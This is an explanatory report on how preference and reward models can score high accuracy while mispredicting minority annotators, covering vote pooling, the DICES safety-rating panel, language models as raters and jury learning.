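# Measuring whether preference models represent minority annotator views

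## How a preference model can look accurate and still ignore a minority

A preference model predicts which of two or more answers a person or group will favour. Companies that build chatbots train these models on the choices of annotators, who read a question with two candidate answers and pick the one they prefer. The companies then use the model's predictions to steer the chatbot. The most common type is the reward model, which gives each answer a single score. Developers usually judge a preference model by its accuracy, which is the share of choices it predicts correctly in data kept out of training. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) reports top results above 95% on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. It also reports that seven reward models with high RewardBench scores fitted the opinions of some demographic groups consistently better than those of others.

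The two findings are compatible because accuracy is either averaged over people or measured against a label that already averages their views. A model can reach a high average by predicting the most common view well and every other view badly. Researchers have devised several tests that would detect this. Some have also asked whether a model predicts dissenters' views better when it is given the annotators' own reasons.

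### From votes to scores

Each row of the training data holds a prompt, two answers and one annotator's choice. MultiPref has four annotators on each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and HelpSteer2 has three to five on each of about 12,000. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual votes in both datasets and found diverging preferences on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even without counting pairs on which annotators saw only ties or slight differences.

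When annotators split on a pair, as they do for many pairs, the developer can keep every vote as its own training example or keep only the majority choice. Keeping only the majority choice discards the soft label, which is the share of annotators who chose each answer. If three of four people pick answer A, the soft label is 75% for A and 25% for B, while the majority label is "A". Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent systems use only the majority label and disregard the soft label as noise. The first public version of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement.

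Next comes the reward model. The standard recipe uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), so confident wrong predictions receive the largest penalties.

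Suppose 80 of 100 annotators prefer A. If the developer keeps all the votes, the total loss is −80 log p − 20 log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability for A. The loss is smallest at p = 0.8, which corresponds to a score gap of log 4, or about 1.39. If the developer takes the majority vote first, the 20 votes for B are discarded, and training keeps widening the gap for as long as it runs. Only the first model learns the 80–20 split, but both give A the higher score. Ordinary accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it is the same for both models.

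The formula also uses the same r(A) no matter who is choosing. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that, when language models are ranked, a single Bradley-Terry fit treats differences between users as noise around a shared ranking.

With more than two answers, the method of pooling votes can change which answer scores highest. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C in that order, and 40 people rank them B, C, A. If the developer keeps every vote, the fitted scores follow the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an answer by the average share of votes it wins against a randomly drawn rival. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved this for annotators who differ in ways the model cannot observe. B comes first because it wins 40% of the votes against A and all of them against C, an average of 70%, while A wins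 60% against each rival. If the developer takes majority votes before fitting, the scores follow Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head victories, and A comes first because it wins both of its contests. Both results assume unlimited comparisons and a score for each answer that can take any value. Keeping every vote therefore gives outvoted people some influence on the scores, but that influence favours compromise answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda count penalises polarising answers, including those that a minority loves.

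Small score gaps matter because the last stage of training can magnify them. Developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. At the theoretical optimum, a score gap g multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by exp(βg), where β is the developer's setting for how strongly training favours high scores. The gap of 1.39 from the 80/20 vote multiplies the odds by 4 when β is 1 and by 1,024 when β is 5, so an answer that one person in five preferred may hardly ever appear.

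### Eighty people, twenty people

The 100 annotators from the earlier example now all judge the same 100 pairs. They form a group of 80 and a group of 20. The groups agree on 70 pairs. On the other 30, everyone in the larger group chooses one answer and everyone in the smaller group chooses the other. The model gets all 70 agreed pairs right and always predicts the larger group's choice on the 30 disputed pairs.

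| Whose choices | 70 agreed pairs | 30 disputed pairs | All 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group (80 people) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller group (20 people) | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Everyone | 100% | 80% | 94% |

The model mispredicts 600 of the 10,000 choices, all made by the same 20 people. If the developer scores the model against majority labels, those 600 errors are not counted and its accuracy is 100%.

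More training would not solve this, because a model that gives one verdict per pair can reach at most 94% accuracy. Switching its verdict on a disputed pair to the smaller group's choice would gain 20 correct predictions and lose 80, so anyone who tunes for overall accuracy will leave the verdict as it is. Doing better requires a model that can give different predictions for different people.

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) simulated 500 users, each with one of five preferred styles of answer. Two styles, held by 60% and 25% of the users, made up the majority, and three styles held by 5% each made up the minority, a neater division than in real groups. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model correctly predicted 71.67% of all choices, but its accuracy was 78.76% for majority users and 31.47% for minority users. Random guessing would score about 50%, since each test is a choice between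 two answers. The model did worse than that for minority users because it applied the majority's preferences to them.

Personalised models, which take in information about the user, do not always fix this. In the same simulation, two such methods scored 30.91% and 33.73% for the minority users. A third reached 69.67%, and the method that Zhao and colleagues propose reached 74.47%, with majority accuracy almost unchanged. The gap is therefore not inevitable, at least when users' preferences are programmed and perfectly consistent.

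Zhang and colleagues used real votes to study a slightly different question, whether a reward model can tell pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels predicted 66.3% of annotators' choices, and a model that gave each answer a range of scores predicted 66.4%, so the two were almost equally accurate. They then measured how often each model ranked a disputed pair as more disputed than an agreed one, where guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley-Terry model scored 0.458 and the other scored 0.615. Training the Bradley-Terry model on every vote did not help (0.438), so better pooling of votes does not solve the problem by itself.

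### Who counts as the minority

A minority view is a judgement held by fewer annotators than the opposing one. But people use "minority" for at least three things, and a result about one can be very weak evidence about the others.

A "minority" can mean the annotators who were outvoted on a single item, who may be different people from item to item. It can also mean a demographic group, such as the followers of one religion, which researchers define before anyone votes and which may side with the majority on most items. Or it can mean one individual with a particular record of choices. The artificial minority in *PAFO* is also a group, but it is defined by taste rather than demography.

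A model can be accurate for most of a group and still fail its dissenters. Suppose that, on some pair, 56 of the 80 people in the larger group choose A, and so do 14 of the 20 in the smaller group. A model that predicts A for everyone is right for 70% of each group. Comparing the groups shows no gap in accuracy, yet the model is wrong for all 30 people who chose B. If the model instead reports the soft label, 70% for A and 30% for B, it describes the crowd exactly but doesn't help predict what any particular person will choose.

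Inferring individuals' views from their group's average is the more common mistake. Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn against this inference, known as the ecological fallacy, in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement. They report that gender, race and political attitudes are associated with different judgements of hate speech and toxicity, but that demographic traits do not consistently explain how people label less socially charged material. A model can match a group's average and still mispredict many of the people in it.

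*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often real people disagree with the consensus. Its 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers, some for harmlessness and some for helpfulness, and could choose either answer or "neutral". Three people judged each pair. An annotator departed from the majority label in 20.2% of cases on harmlessness and 23.3% on helpfulness. The paper also scores a hypothetical predictor that always outputs the majority label, which no actual model could use because it needs the real votes. This predictor matched individuals' choices 79.8% and 76.7% of the time, but it necessarily scored zero on the items where the individual dissented.

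Then they gave four language models from 2024 and 2025 a few examples of one annotator's past judgements and asked for that annotator's next one. On average, the predictions were right only 49.0% and 52.7% of the time, far below the imaginary predictor, but they correctly predicted 36.7% and 36.0% of the dissenting choices. That is only slightly better than the 33% expected from random guessing among three options. Better evidence that the models learned from the examples is that they departed from the consensus 12 to 15 percentage points more often when the annotator did. Even so, the method's overall accuracy did not clearly beat that of always predicting each annotator's own most frequent label.

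### Four kinds of test

Per-group accuracy is the share of one group's own choices that the model predicts correctly. In the example of the 80 and the 20, it is 100% for the 80 and 70% for the 20, which makes it easy to see that the model predicts the smaller group's choices less accurately.

The second test measures the distance between the model's predicted shares and the soft label. If people split 80/20 in A's favor and the model gives A a 99% chance, it picks the winner but is off by 19 points. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) turns this idea into a formal criterion.

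In a simulated panel, or jury, a researcher combines predicted votes from modelled annotators into a verdict. The researcher also chooses the panel's members. A panel with ten members from each group would tie on a pair that the full crowd decides by four to one.

Finally, one can test whether the model can predict specific individuals' choices from their earlier ones. The relevant results are those on the dissent subset, the items where a person disagrees with the majority or with a pooled model, because a predictor that has learned only the consensus gets none of these right.

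### When a dissent is just a mistake

All of this assumes that an outvoted choice expresses a view, but some are mistakes made by people who misread the question, clicked the wrong button or got tired. If three annotators agree about everything but each slips independently 10% of the time, they will be unanimous on only 73% of items. The other 27% will show a 2–1 split, which looks like dissent even though the annotators hold the same views.

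The real rate of slips may be higher. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. Such inconsistency also limits how well any model can predict an individual's responses, but He and colleagues did not retest their annotators, so the limit for their data is unknown. A single dissenting vote doesn't show whether the annotator holds a minority view or made a slip. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could come from one person misreading the post.

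*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses the size of the disagreement to guess whether a minority group's label reflects a genuine cultural preference or noise. The higher a reward model for the general population scores the answer that the minority rejected over the one it chose, the more likely the method considers the label to be noise, and the less weight it gives that label in training. This makes sense for labelling mistakes, but a strong and sincere minority objection would look the same in the data, so the method would also give it little weight.

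A better response is to ask the annotators again. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for an inference task rather than a preference task. Four annotators labelled 500 items, deciding whether one sentence makes another true, false or neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label. At least a month later, each of them judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who had written them. *VariErr NLI* counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their own reason. Of 878 distinct labels, 749 remained, so about 15% were errors by this standard. The items still had one and a half labels each on average, which means the original split votes contained both error and real disagreement.

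One of their items shows how this works and where it is weak. In the first sentence, a newspaper insert costs as little as 5 or 6 cents, and in the second it costs as much as $5. One annotator had marked the second sentence as true, but this was clearly a slip, since all four annotators, including that one, rejected the reason on a second look. Another had marked it as false because the text mentions cents and not dollars. This annotator later withdrew the reason, so the label counts as an error even though two colleagues found the reason sensible. Everyone had read everyone else's reasons by then, so some annotators may have withdrawn theirs because they were persuaded, not because they had discovered a mistake.

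Error seems to account for the smaller part of the disagreement in preference data. When Zhang and colleagues sorted disputed pairs by cause, faults in the answers, which one annotator may miss and another may punish, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Differences over length played a part in 38% and 44%. Many of the minority views in such data are therefore sincere, but they concern how long an answer should be. It is debatable whether a reward model should represent these views as carefully as moral objections, and votes alone don't distinguish the two.

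### What written reasons could add

The best argument for collecting annotators' written reasons for their choices is that a reason can show that a dissent is considered and what the annotator objected to. If someone writes that they rejected an answer because it lectures the user, a model can apply that objection to other answers that lecture. The vote alone could also reflect a dislike of the answer's length, tone or third paragraph.

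There is some evidence that this works for individuals. He and colleagues had annotators watch a replay of their own session and explain their choices aloud, then added the transcripts to the examples given to the language models. Average accuracy across all items rose from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness; only the second gain was statistically significant. The dissent figures given earlier combine prompts with and without reasons, so they do not show whether the reasons improved accuracy for dissenters. He and colleagues also acknowledge that an explanation given afterwards may partly rationalise a choice instead of recording how the person made it.

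A more basic worry is that most reasons come from the majority. If all 100 annotators in the example explained all their choices on the 30 disputed pairs, the model would receive 2,400 reasons for the larger group's answers and 600 for the smaller group's. It might well become better at predicting the most common judgement without becoming better at predicting those who disagree with it, which is majority-view fitting. In a less extreme example, where the model's predictions for the larger group could still improve, a gain of five points for the 80 people would lift overall accuracy by four points even if nothing changed for the other 20. A researcher who reports only overall accuracy could easily take this as proof that reasons help. Testing whether they improve predictions for dissenters requires measuring accuracy on the dissent subset, with and without the reasons, and including a control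 such as reasons from the wrong annotator.

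## DICES: safety ratings from a balanced panel of raters

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, note that most annotation tasks have only three to five raters per item. A demographic group may then contribute one rating or none, which is too few to estimate what share of the group objects to a particular answer. DICES, short for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety, has more than 100 ratings for each of 350 chatbot conversations, enough to approximate a soft label for each group on each conversation. The raters judged whether a reply was safe rather than choosing between two replies, so DICES can test a preference model only indirectly. The minorities of interest are mostly demographic groups, but the ratings also show which raters were in the minority on each conversation.

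### Recruiting the raters

The conversations come from a corpus of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, into unsafe replies. None is longer than five turns. Aroyo and colleagues drew two samples from this corpus. For DICES-990, 173 raters in the US and India each rated some of the 990 conversations, which gave 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. For DICES-350, 123 raters in the US each rated all 350 conversations, so differences between groups of these raters cannot come from seeing different conversations. Most later research uses DICES-350.

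The plan for DICES-350 was to recruit equal numbers of raters from twelve groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. After quality checks, 104 raters remained: 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. The panel is fairly even by race but not by age, as 49 of the 104 belong to Gen Z. Even a perfectly balanced panel would not match the makeup of the US population, so a "majority" in DICES refers only to this panel.

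The quality checks also changed the makeup of the panel. Of the 19 raters who were dropped, 14 were men, six were Black and none were Latine. Some had finished suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same rating. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that raters were also flagged for disagreeing unusually often with others, although someone then inspected each case by hand. This filter is awkward for a dataset meant to preserve disagreement, because it may also remove sincere dissenters. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, were more lenient and kept 112 raters, so figures for the same conversation differ slightly between papers.

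### One "Yes" makes a reply unsafe

Each overall rating comes from one rater's answers to 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply: eight about harmful content, four about unfair bias, one about misinformation, one about political affiliation and two about polarising topics and endorsements. Raters answered each question "No", "Yes" or "Unsure". The rating is unsafe if any answer is "Yes", unsure if there is no "Yes" but at least one "Unsure", and safe if all 16 answers are "No". Of the 36,400 ratings from the 104 raters, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

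This rule is sensitive to accidental answers. If a rater who sees nothing wrong has a 1% chance of ticking "Yes" by accident on each of the 16 questions, and these accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. So some of the unsafe ratings on harmless replies are probably noise.

Every unsafe rating comes with a coded reason. Movva and colleagues group the 16 questions into five categories and report the share of raters who flagged each category for some sample conversations. In one, a user complains about people who won't move on from the Holocaust, and the chatbot asks what the Holocaust is. In another, a user asks for a joke about white people, and the chatbot replies that it couldn't find a good one and asks whether the user has one. The overall votes are almost the same, with 45.5% of raters calling the first reply unsafe and 47.3% the second, but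 only 3.6% saw unfair bias in the first, against 33.9% in the second. A model trained only on the overall votes would get nearly the same signal from both replies, despite the difference in raters' reasons.

The codes have gaps that free text might fill. A rater who finds a reply safe answers "No" throughout and gives no positive reason, so when most of the panel calls a reply unsafe, the dissenters' reasoning goes unrecorded. The codes also don't show what the rater was judging, so raters who objected to different things could tick the same box. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) inferred simple rules from each rater's votes, such as that a reply is unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. They then compared these rules with ones inferred from experts' labels. Some raters had misunderstood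 the task and marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, even when the chatbot replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot dodged a hateful remark instead of rejecting it, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question. Those objections were defensible, because the instructions were unclear on these points.

Trust and safety experts at Google also labelled the 350 conversations, and their labels differ from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. On 30% of the conversations, roughly 105, the experts said unsafe and the crowd's majority said safe. The reverse happened on only 4%, or about 14. Any raters who voted "unsafe" on those 105 conversations agreed with the experts, but that doesn't make them right, since the experts also write the guidelines and may be applying a policy that ordinary users wouldn't endorse. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, which compares the two sets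 of labels, traces the disagreements to the structure and content of the dialogues and to raters' rationales, and argues against treating the expert labels as the truth.

### How much the members of a group agree

A group's soft label is more informative about its members when they mostly agree. Aroyo and colleagues measured agreement within each racial group in three ways, and the ranking of the groups depends on the measure used.

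Plurality size is the share of raters who gave the most popular rating. Negentropy, the negative of entropy, is p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃, where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of safe, unsafe and unsure ratings. It is zero when everyone agrees and falls as the ratings spread more evenly, so a higher value means more agreement. On both measures, White raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did, and multiracial raters significantly less.

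Inter-rater reliability corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. A standard version is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Reliability is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when two ratings of the same conversation match no more often than two ratings picked at random from the whole dataset. Latine raters had significantly higher reliability than the other groups.

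This can happen, for example, with two hypothetical groups, X and Y. For every conversation, 90% of raters in group X say "safe". In group Y, 80% say "safe" for half the conversations and 80% say "unsafe" for the other half.

| Measure | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality size | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Entropy, in bits (lower means more agreement) | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0 | 0.36 |

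Two raters from group X differ on only 18% of conversations, but chance would predict the same rate, so they show no sign of agreeing about which conversations are worse. Two raters from group Y differ more often, on 32%, but chance would predict 50%. Group Y is more useful for testing a preference model because its members have a shared view of which replies are unsafe, and the model's predictions can be compared with that view.

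Something similar may explain the DICES results. Movva and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which White raters gave the fewest unsafe ratings on average, and when a group mostly answers "safe", its plurality size and negentropy rise without raising alpha by much. The low agreement among multiracial raters is harder to dismiss as an artefact, because they are the smallest group and the most popular answer in a small sample tends to look more popular than it is, which would raise measured agreement. But "multiracial" covers people with very different backgrounds, so there was less reason to expect a common view.

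### What 21 raters can and cannot show

Suppose that one third of all the people who might have joined the panel's Asian group would call a certain reply unsafe. The panel has 21 Asian raters, and their share will miss one third by some amount simply because of who happened to be recruited. The typical size of the miss is the standard error:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.333 × 0.667 / 21) ≈ 0.103

The standard error is about 10 percentage points. In roughly 95% of such samples, the observed share would fall within two standard errors, between 13% and 54%. For the full panel of 104, the standard error is 4.6 points.

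The error is larger when comparing two groups. With 21 raters in each and true shares near one third, the difference has a standard error of 14.5 points, so a gap on a single conversation must reach about 29 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The original twelve combinations of age and race have only eight or nine raters each, which raises the standard error of a single group's share to about 16 points.

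Homan and colleagues open with a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the reply unsafe, against 36% of the 25 White raters. This gap of 34 points is about two and a half times its standard error. On the same conversation, 67% of the oldest raters and 55% of Gen Z said "unsafe", but that difference is only about as large as its standard error, so it isn't evidence that the age groups disagree. Even the racial gap should be read with some care, because with 350 conversations to choose from, chance alone would produce a handful of gaps that large between any two groups. This one is convincing because the conversation refers to lynching.

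Group majorities are unreliable for the same reason. If a third of the wider group would say "unsafe", 21 raters will still produce an "unsafe" majority about 6% of the time, and if the true share is 45%, about a third of the time. A researcher who picks a group's dissent subset from its votes will therefore include some conversations on which the group only seems to dissent, and a good model will be marked wrong on those. One remedy is to choose the items using half of the group's raters and score the model on the votes of the other half.

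Averaging over 350 conversations only partly reduces the error, because the same 21 people rated all of them. If a few are unusually strict, they raise the group's share everywhere. Suppose raters' overall rates of "unsafe" vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. The group's average then has a standard error of 20/√21, or 4.4 points, however many conversations they rate. If the errors were independent across conversations, it would be about half a point. Estimating the wider group's views more precisely would require more raters, since more conversations only add information about these 21 people.

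That limit also applies to later papers that use the same data. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) uses DICES and a second safety dataset, BeaverTails, but no new annotators. If several such papers report the same finding about Black or Latine raters, for example, those findings may all come from the same two dozen people.

### Race, gender and age in combination

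Homan and colleagues tried to separate the strictness of individual raters from the effects of their demographic groups. They pooled both DICES samples, with 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 ratings, and fitted Bayesian multilevel models. In these, the tendency to call a reply unsafe is a sum of terms:

baseline + rater's own strictness + conversation's own riskiness + effects of race, gender, age and education

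The simpler models treat the demographic effects as separate, while the "intersectional" models let them combine, so being a woman can have a different effect for Asian raters than for White raters. "Bayesian" means each estimate comes with a range of plausible values.

Race predicted ratings in combination with other factors, but not clearly on its own once those factors were held constant. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White raters of either gender. Severity made the most difference to Indigenous raters, whose estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% on conversations that experts considered benign to 53% on extreme ones. For White raters, the two figures differed by only 11 points. However, there were only ten Indigenous raters. Homan and colleagues estimated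 that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to say "unsafe", but the plausible range was 0.79 to 15.71, so they may actually have been less likely. The paper is also inconsistent about age. Its discussion says younger raters were more likely to say "unsafe", but one passage in the results says older raters gave fewer safe ratings.

Homan and colleagues report that their intersectional models, which include combinations of demographic traits, predicted about as well as the simpler ones. A model given only the identities of the rater and the conversation accounted for 59% of the variation, and adding every demographic term and combination raised this to 60%. Demographic labels are therefore nearly redundant once a rater's earlier ratings are available. The labels might matter more for a rater with no earlier ratings, but how much is disputed.

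Oesterling and colleagues looked instead for objections that a majority vote hides. They fitted their rules to the majority label within each demographic group and again to the majority label of the whole panel. Most groups had distinct rules identifying replies that the group considered unsafe but the panel did not. In a comparison between groups, one rule identified a chatbot recommending tea for a cough, which college-educated raters called unsafe and raters with a high-school education or less called safe. These group majorities are subject to the sampling error described above. By design, a rule can only count towards "unsafe", so the method can find a group that objects to something the panel accepts, but it cannot represent a group that accepts something the panel rejects.

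### Language models against the panel

In the first substantial test of language models on DICES, Movva and colleagues asked five models from 2024 to rate each of the 350 conversations from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe). They then converted the scores to safe or unsafe and correlated them with the share of the 112 raters who had said "unsafe". The correlation was 0.59 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for the median human rater, so GPT-4 tracked the panel's average better than most of its members did. The average of three randomly chosen raters did better, at 0.72. The averages of two random halves of the panel correlated at 0.95, so the panel's average is stable, and GPT-4's differences from it were mostly real disagreements rather than noise from the choice of raters.

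GPT-4 rated 27 replies safe that most raters considered unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot gave mild advice about medical, legal, financial or personal matters. One was the reply about tea for a cough, which 63.4% of raters called unsafe and GPT-4 gave the safest possible score. GPT-4 was stricter than the raters about stereotypes and about replies that left a hateful remark unchallenged.

GPT-4 scored 0.59 with a prompt that asked for a short analysis before the rating, and 0.47 without the analysis. Model-written reasoning slightly improved the scores of two other models and lowered those of the remaining two, including Llama 3.1 405B, which fell from 0.58 to 0.53. All these figures measure fit to the pooled panel, so GPT-4's gain could come entirely from fitting the majority view better.

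Movva and colleagues then compared ten groups defined by race and gender. GPT-4 did not match any group significantly better or worse than it matched random sets of raters of the same size. But the test could have missed sizeable gaps, so this result does not show that GPT-4 matched all the groups equally well. For Latine women, for instance, a random set of raters could have produced any correlation between 0.44 and 0.64. Individual raters' agreement with GPT-4 also varied about as much within a group as across the whole panel.

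In a more direct test, GPT-4 predicted which of two groups had found a conversation more unsafe. White raters were compared with Black, Asian and Latine raters in turn, and each time the correlation between GPT-4's answers and the measured gaps was close to zero. Some of this failure was unavoidable, because the measured gaps on single conversations are noisy. But telling GPT-4 to answer as a member of a particular group usually left its rating unchanged, and when the rating did change, it didn't move towards the group's real ratings.

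Newer models have not closed the gap with the panel. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can stand in for one human rater. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each conversation, replaces one with the model's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the replacement does not increase disagreement by more than a tenth, with a margin for chance. Human raters on DICES-350 had an alpha of only 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test. Alpha fell to 0.14 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a rater, and to 0.16 with either of two GPT-5.6 models. Of the eleven models, only Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, raised it, to 0.22. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on more of the study's 20 datasets than any other model, so general ability evidently doesn't guarantee agreement with these raters.

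Four of the eleven models passed on the pooled panel. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within each group, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them, and the other three failed among Latine raters. This is the clearest case on DICES where a pooled result hid failures in one group. The test's design made this predictable, because in their simulations with a larger and a smaller group, a model that followed only the larger one passed at high rates. However, the three models may have predicted Latine raters' answers no worse than anyone else's and failed because the test was harder to pass for that group. Latine raters had the highest reliability of any group in Aroyo and colleagues' analysis, and when raters agree more with each other, a model has to match them more closely to pass.

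### From safety ratings to preferences

All of these models gave safety ratings, as the human raters did. A reward model's scores have no fixed meaning, so testing one on DICES requires turning the ratings into comparisons. The obvious way is to pair conversations where a rater called one reply safe and the other unsafe, then check whether the model scores the safe reply higher. A rater who called 210 replies safe and 116 unsafe, close to the average split, supplies over 24,000 such pairs. The researcher can then calculate per-group accuracy as usual, but the pairs are not independent judgements, because they all come from that rater's 350 ratings.

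The two replies answer different prompts, but Bradley-Terry training only compares answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to every answer to one prompt would not change the model's predicted preferences between those answers, but it would move that conversation up the ranking relative to the others. A reward model could therefore rank every pair of answers to the same prompt correctly and still do badly on DICES. The gap between two groups' scores is easier to interpret than either score alone, because these per-prompt offsets are the same for both groups. The offsets could still happen to be higher on topics where one group is stricter.

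One could instead pair each reply with a refusal written for the same prompt and assume that anyone who called the reply unsafe would prefer the refusal. That assumption is untested because no rater judged the refusals, and the raters who objected when the chatbot dodged a hateful remark might also have disliked them.

Any method of converting the ratings into pairs loses information. If a rater called two replies safe, the ratings don't show which one the rater preferred, although the rater may have thought one much better. "Unsure" ratings have to be dropped or counted as safe or unsafe. The ratings also don't measure helpfulness, since a useless reply can be safe. A DICES test can therefore show whether a reward model's scores follow one group's safety judgments more closely than another's, but not which answers either group would choose.

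If a model predicts each group's share of "unsafe" votes, its output needs no conversion, but any comparison with the observed share should allow for sampling error. Where the true share is one third, even a perfect model would typically miss the observed share by 9 percentage points for the 25 White raters and 13 points for the 13 multiracial raters. A researcher who compared these errors without adjusting for group size would wrongly conclude that the model served multiracial people worse.

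DIVE, a successor to DICES, applies the same approach to text-to-image models. Raters from intersecting demographic groups judge the safety of images generated from about 1,000 prompts. Like the DICES raters, they judge items one at a time, so testing a preference model on DIVE would require the same kind of conversion.

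## Jury learning: predicting the votes of a chosen panel

Few datasets have as many ratings per item as DICES. One widely used collection of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan has five toxicity ratings per comment, from a pool of 17,280 annotators. For most of those comments, nobody knows how the Black women in the pool, for example, would have rated them. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning in 2022 to fill in the missing ratings. The minority is usually a demographic group, but the model predicts how each individual annotator would have rated a comment. A practitioner chooses which kinds of annotator sit on the panel that decides.

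### From a comment to a verdict

The annotators rated comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The model predicts one annotator's rating by combining embeddings (lists of numbers) that describe the comment, the annotator and the annotator's groups.

The comment's embedding comes from BERTweet, a language model pretrained on English tweets, so the jury learning model can predict ratings for comments that nobody has rated. Each annotator has an embedding of 32 numbers. These start out random, and training adjusts them to help predict that person's ratings. Each group, such as women or conservatives, also has an embedding that its members share. Most annotators rated only about 20 comments, so the group embeddings let the model also learn from the ratings of people with the same traits. The annotator embedding captures how the person differs from them.

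A network designed for recommender systems then turns all this into a number:

predicted rating = f(comment, annotator, annotator's groups)

The function f has to include interactions between its inputs. If it only added a term for the annotator to a term for the comment, some annotators would be stricter than others, but all would rank the comments in the same order. The network also multiplies the inputs, so it can represent someone who tolerates swearing but objects to jokes about immigrants.

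The practitioner describes each of the jury's twelve seats, as loosely as "woman" or as narrowly as "Black LGBTQ+ woman". The software fills each seat with a randomly drawn annotator who fits the description, and the model predicts that annotator's rating. The jury's score is the mean of the twelve predictions. The software repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median score as the verdict, where a score of 1 or more counts as toxic. It also reports how many of the juries reached each verdict.

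Suppose the model predicts that members of group X will rate a comment 0.4 on average, and that members of group Y, whom the comment mocks, will rate it 2.0. A jury with nine members of X and three of Y has an expected score of (9 × 0.4 + 3 × 2.0) / 12 = 0.8, so the verdict is "not toxic". With six members of each, the score is 1.2 and the verdict is "toxic". The verdict changes when Y gets a fifth seat, which raises the score from 0.93 to 1.07. The verdict also depends on how votes are combined. If every member of X voted "not toxic", every member of Y voted "toxic" and the majority decided, Y would need seven seats for a "toxic" verdict.

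The software can also search for the smallest change in a jury's composition that would reverse its verdict. This shows how contested the verdict is, but it would also help someone choose a jury to get a particular result. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations tell the people affected who is on their juries.

The same design could predict preferences between two answers. The model would predict each juror's score for both answers and count the higher-scoring one as that juror's vote. So far, however, the experiments have mostly used ratings of single texts.

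### How accurate the predicted votes were

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 comments with 24,545 individual ratings. They compared it with a BERTweet classifier trained on pooled labels, which makes one prediction per comment regardless of who is rating. They also removed the annotator embeddings from their own model to see how well it did with groups alone. They measured error as the average distance between a predicted rating and the person's actual rating.

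| Model | Error on individual ratings |
|---|---|
| Pooled classifier | 0.90 |
| Comment and groups | 0.81 |
| Comment, groups and individual annotator | 0.61 |

About two thirds of the improvement, 0.20 of the 0.29 points, came from adding the individual annotator as an input. Gordon and colleagues did not test a model with individual annotators but without groups, so these figures don't show whether the groups added anything beyond the individual.

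The pooled classifier's error was 0.83 for Asian annotators, 0.87 for White annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. With jury learning, the errors were 0.62, 0.60 and 0.65 respectively. The error fell most for Black annotators, and the gap between the highest and lowest group errors shrank from 0.29 to 0.05.

These averages cover all of a group's ratings, including the many on which its members agree with everyone else, so they don't give the error on the dissent subset. Part of the gain may also reflect how people use the scale. If someone rates every comment a point higher than others do, a model can remove that error by learning the person's average, without learning which comments the person finds especially toxic.

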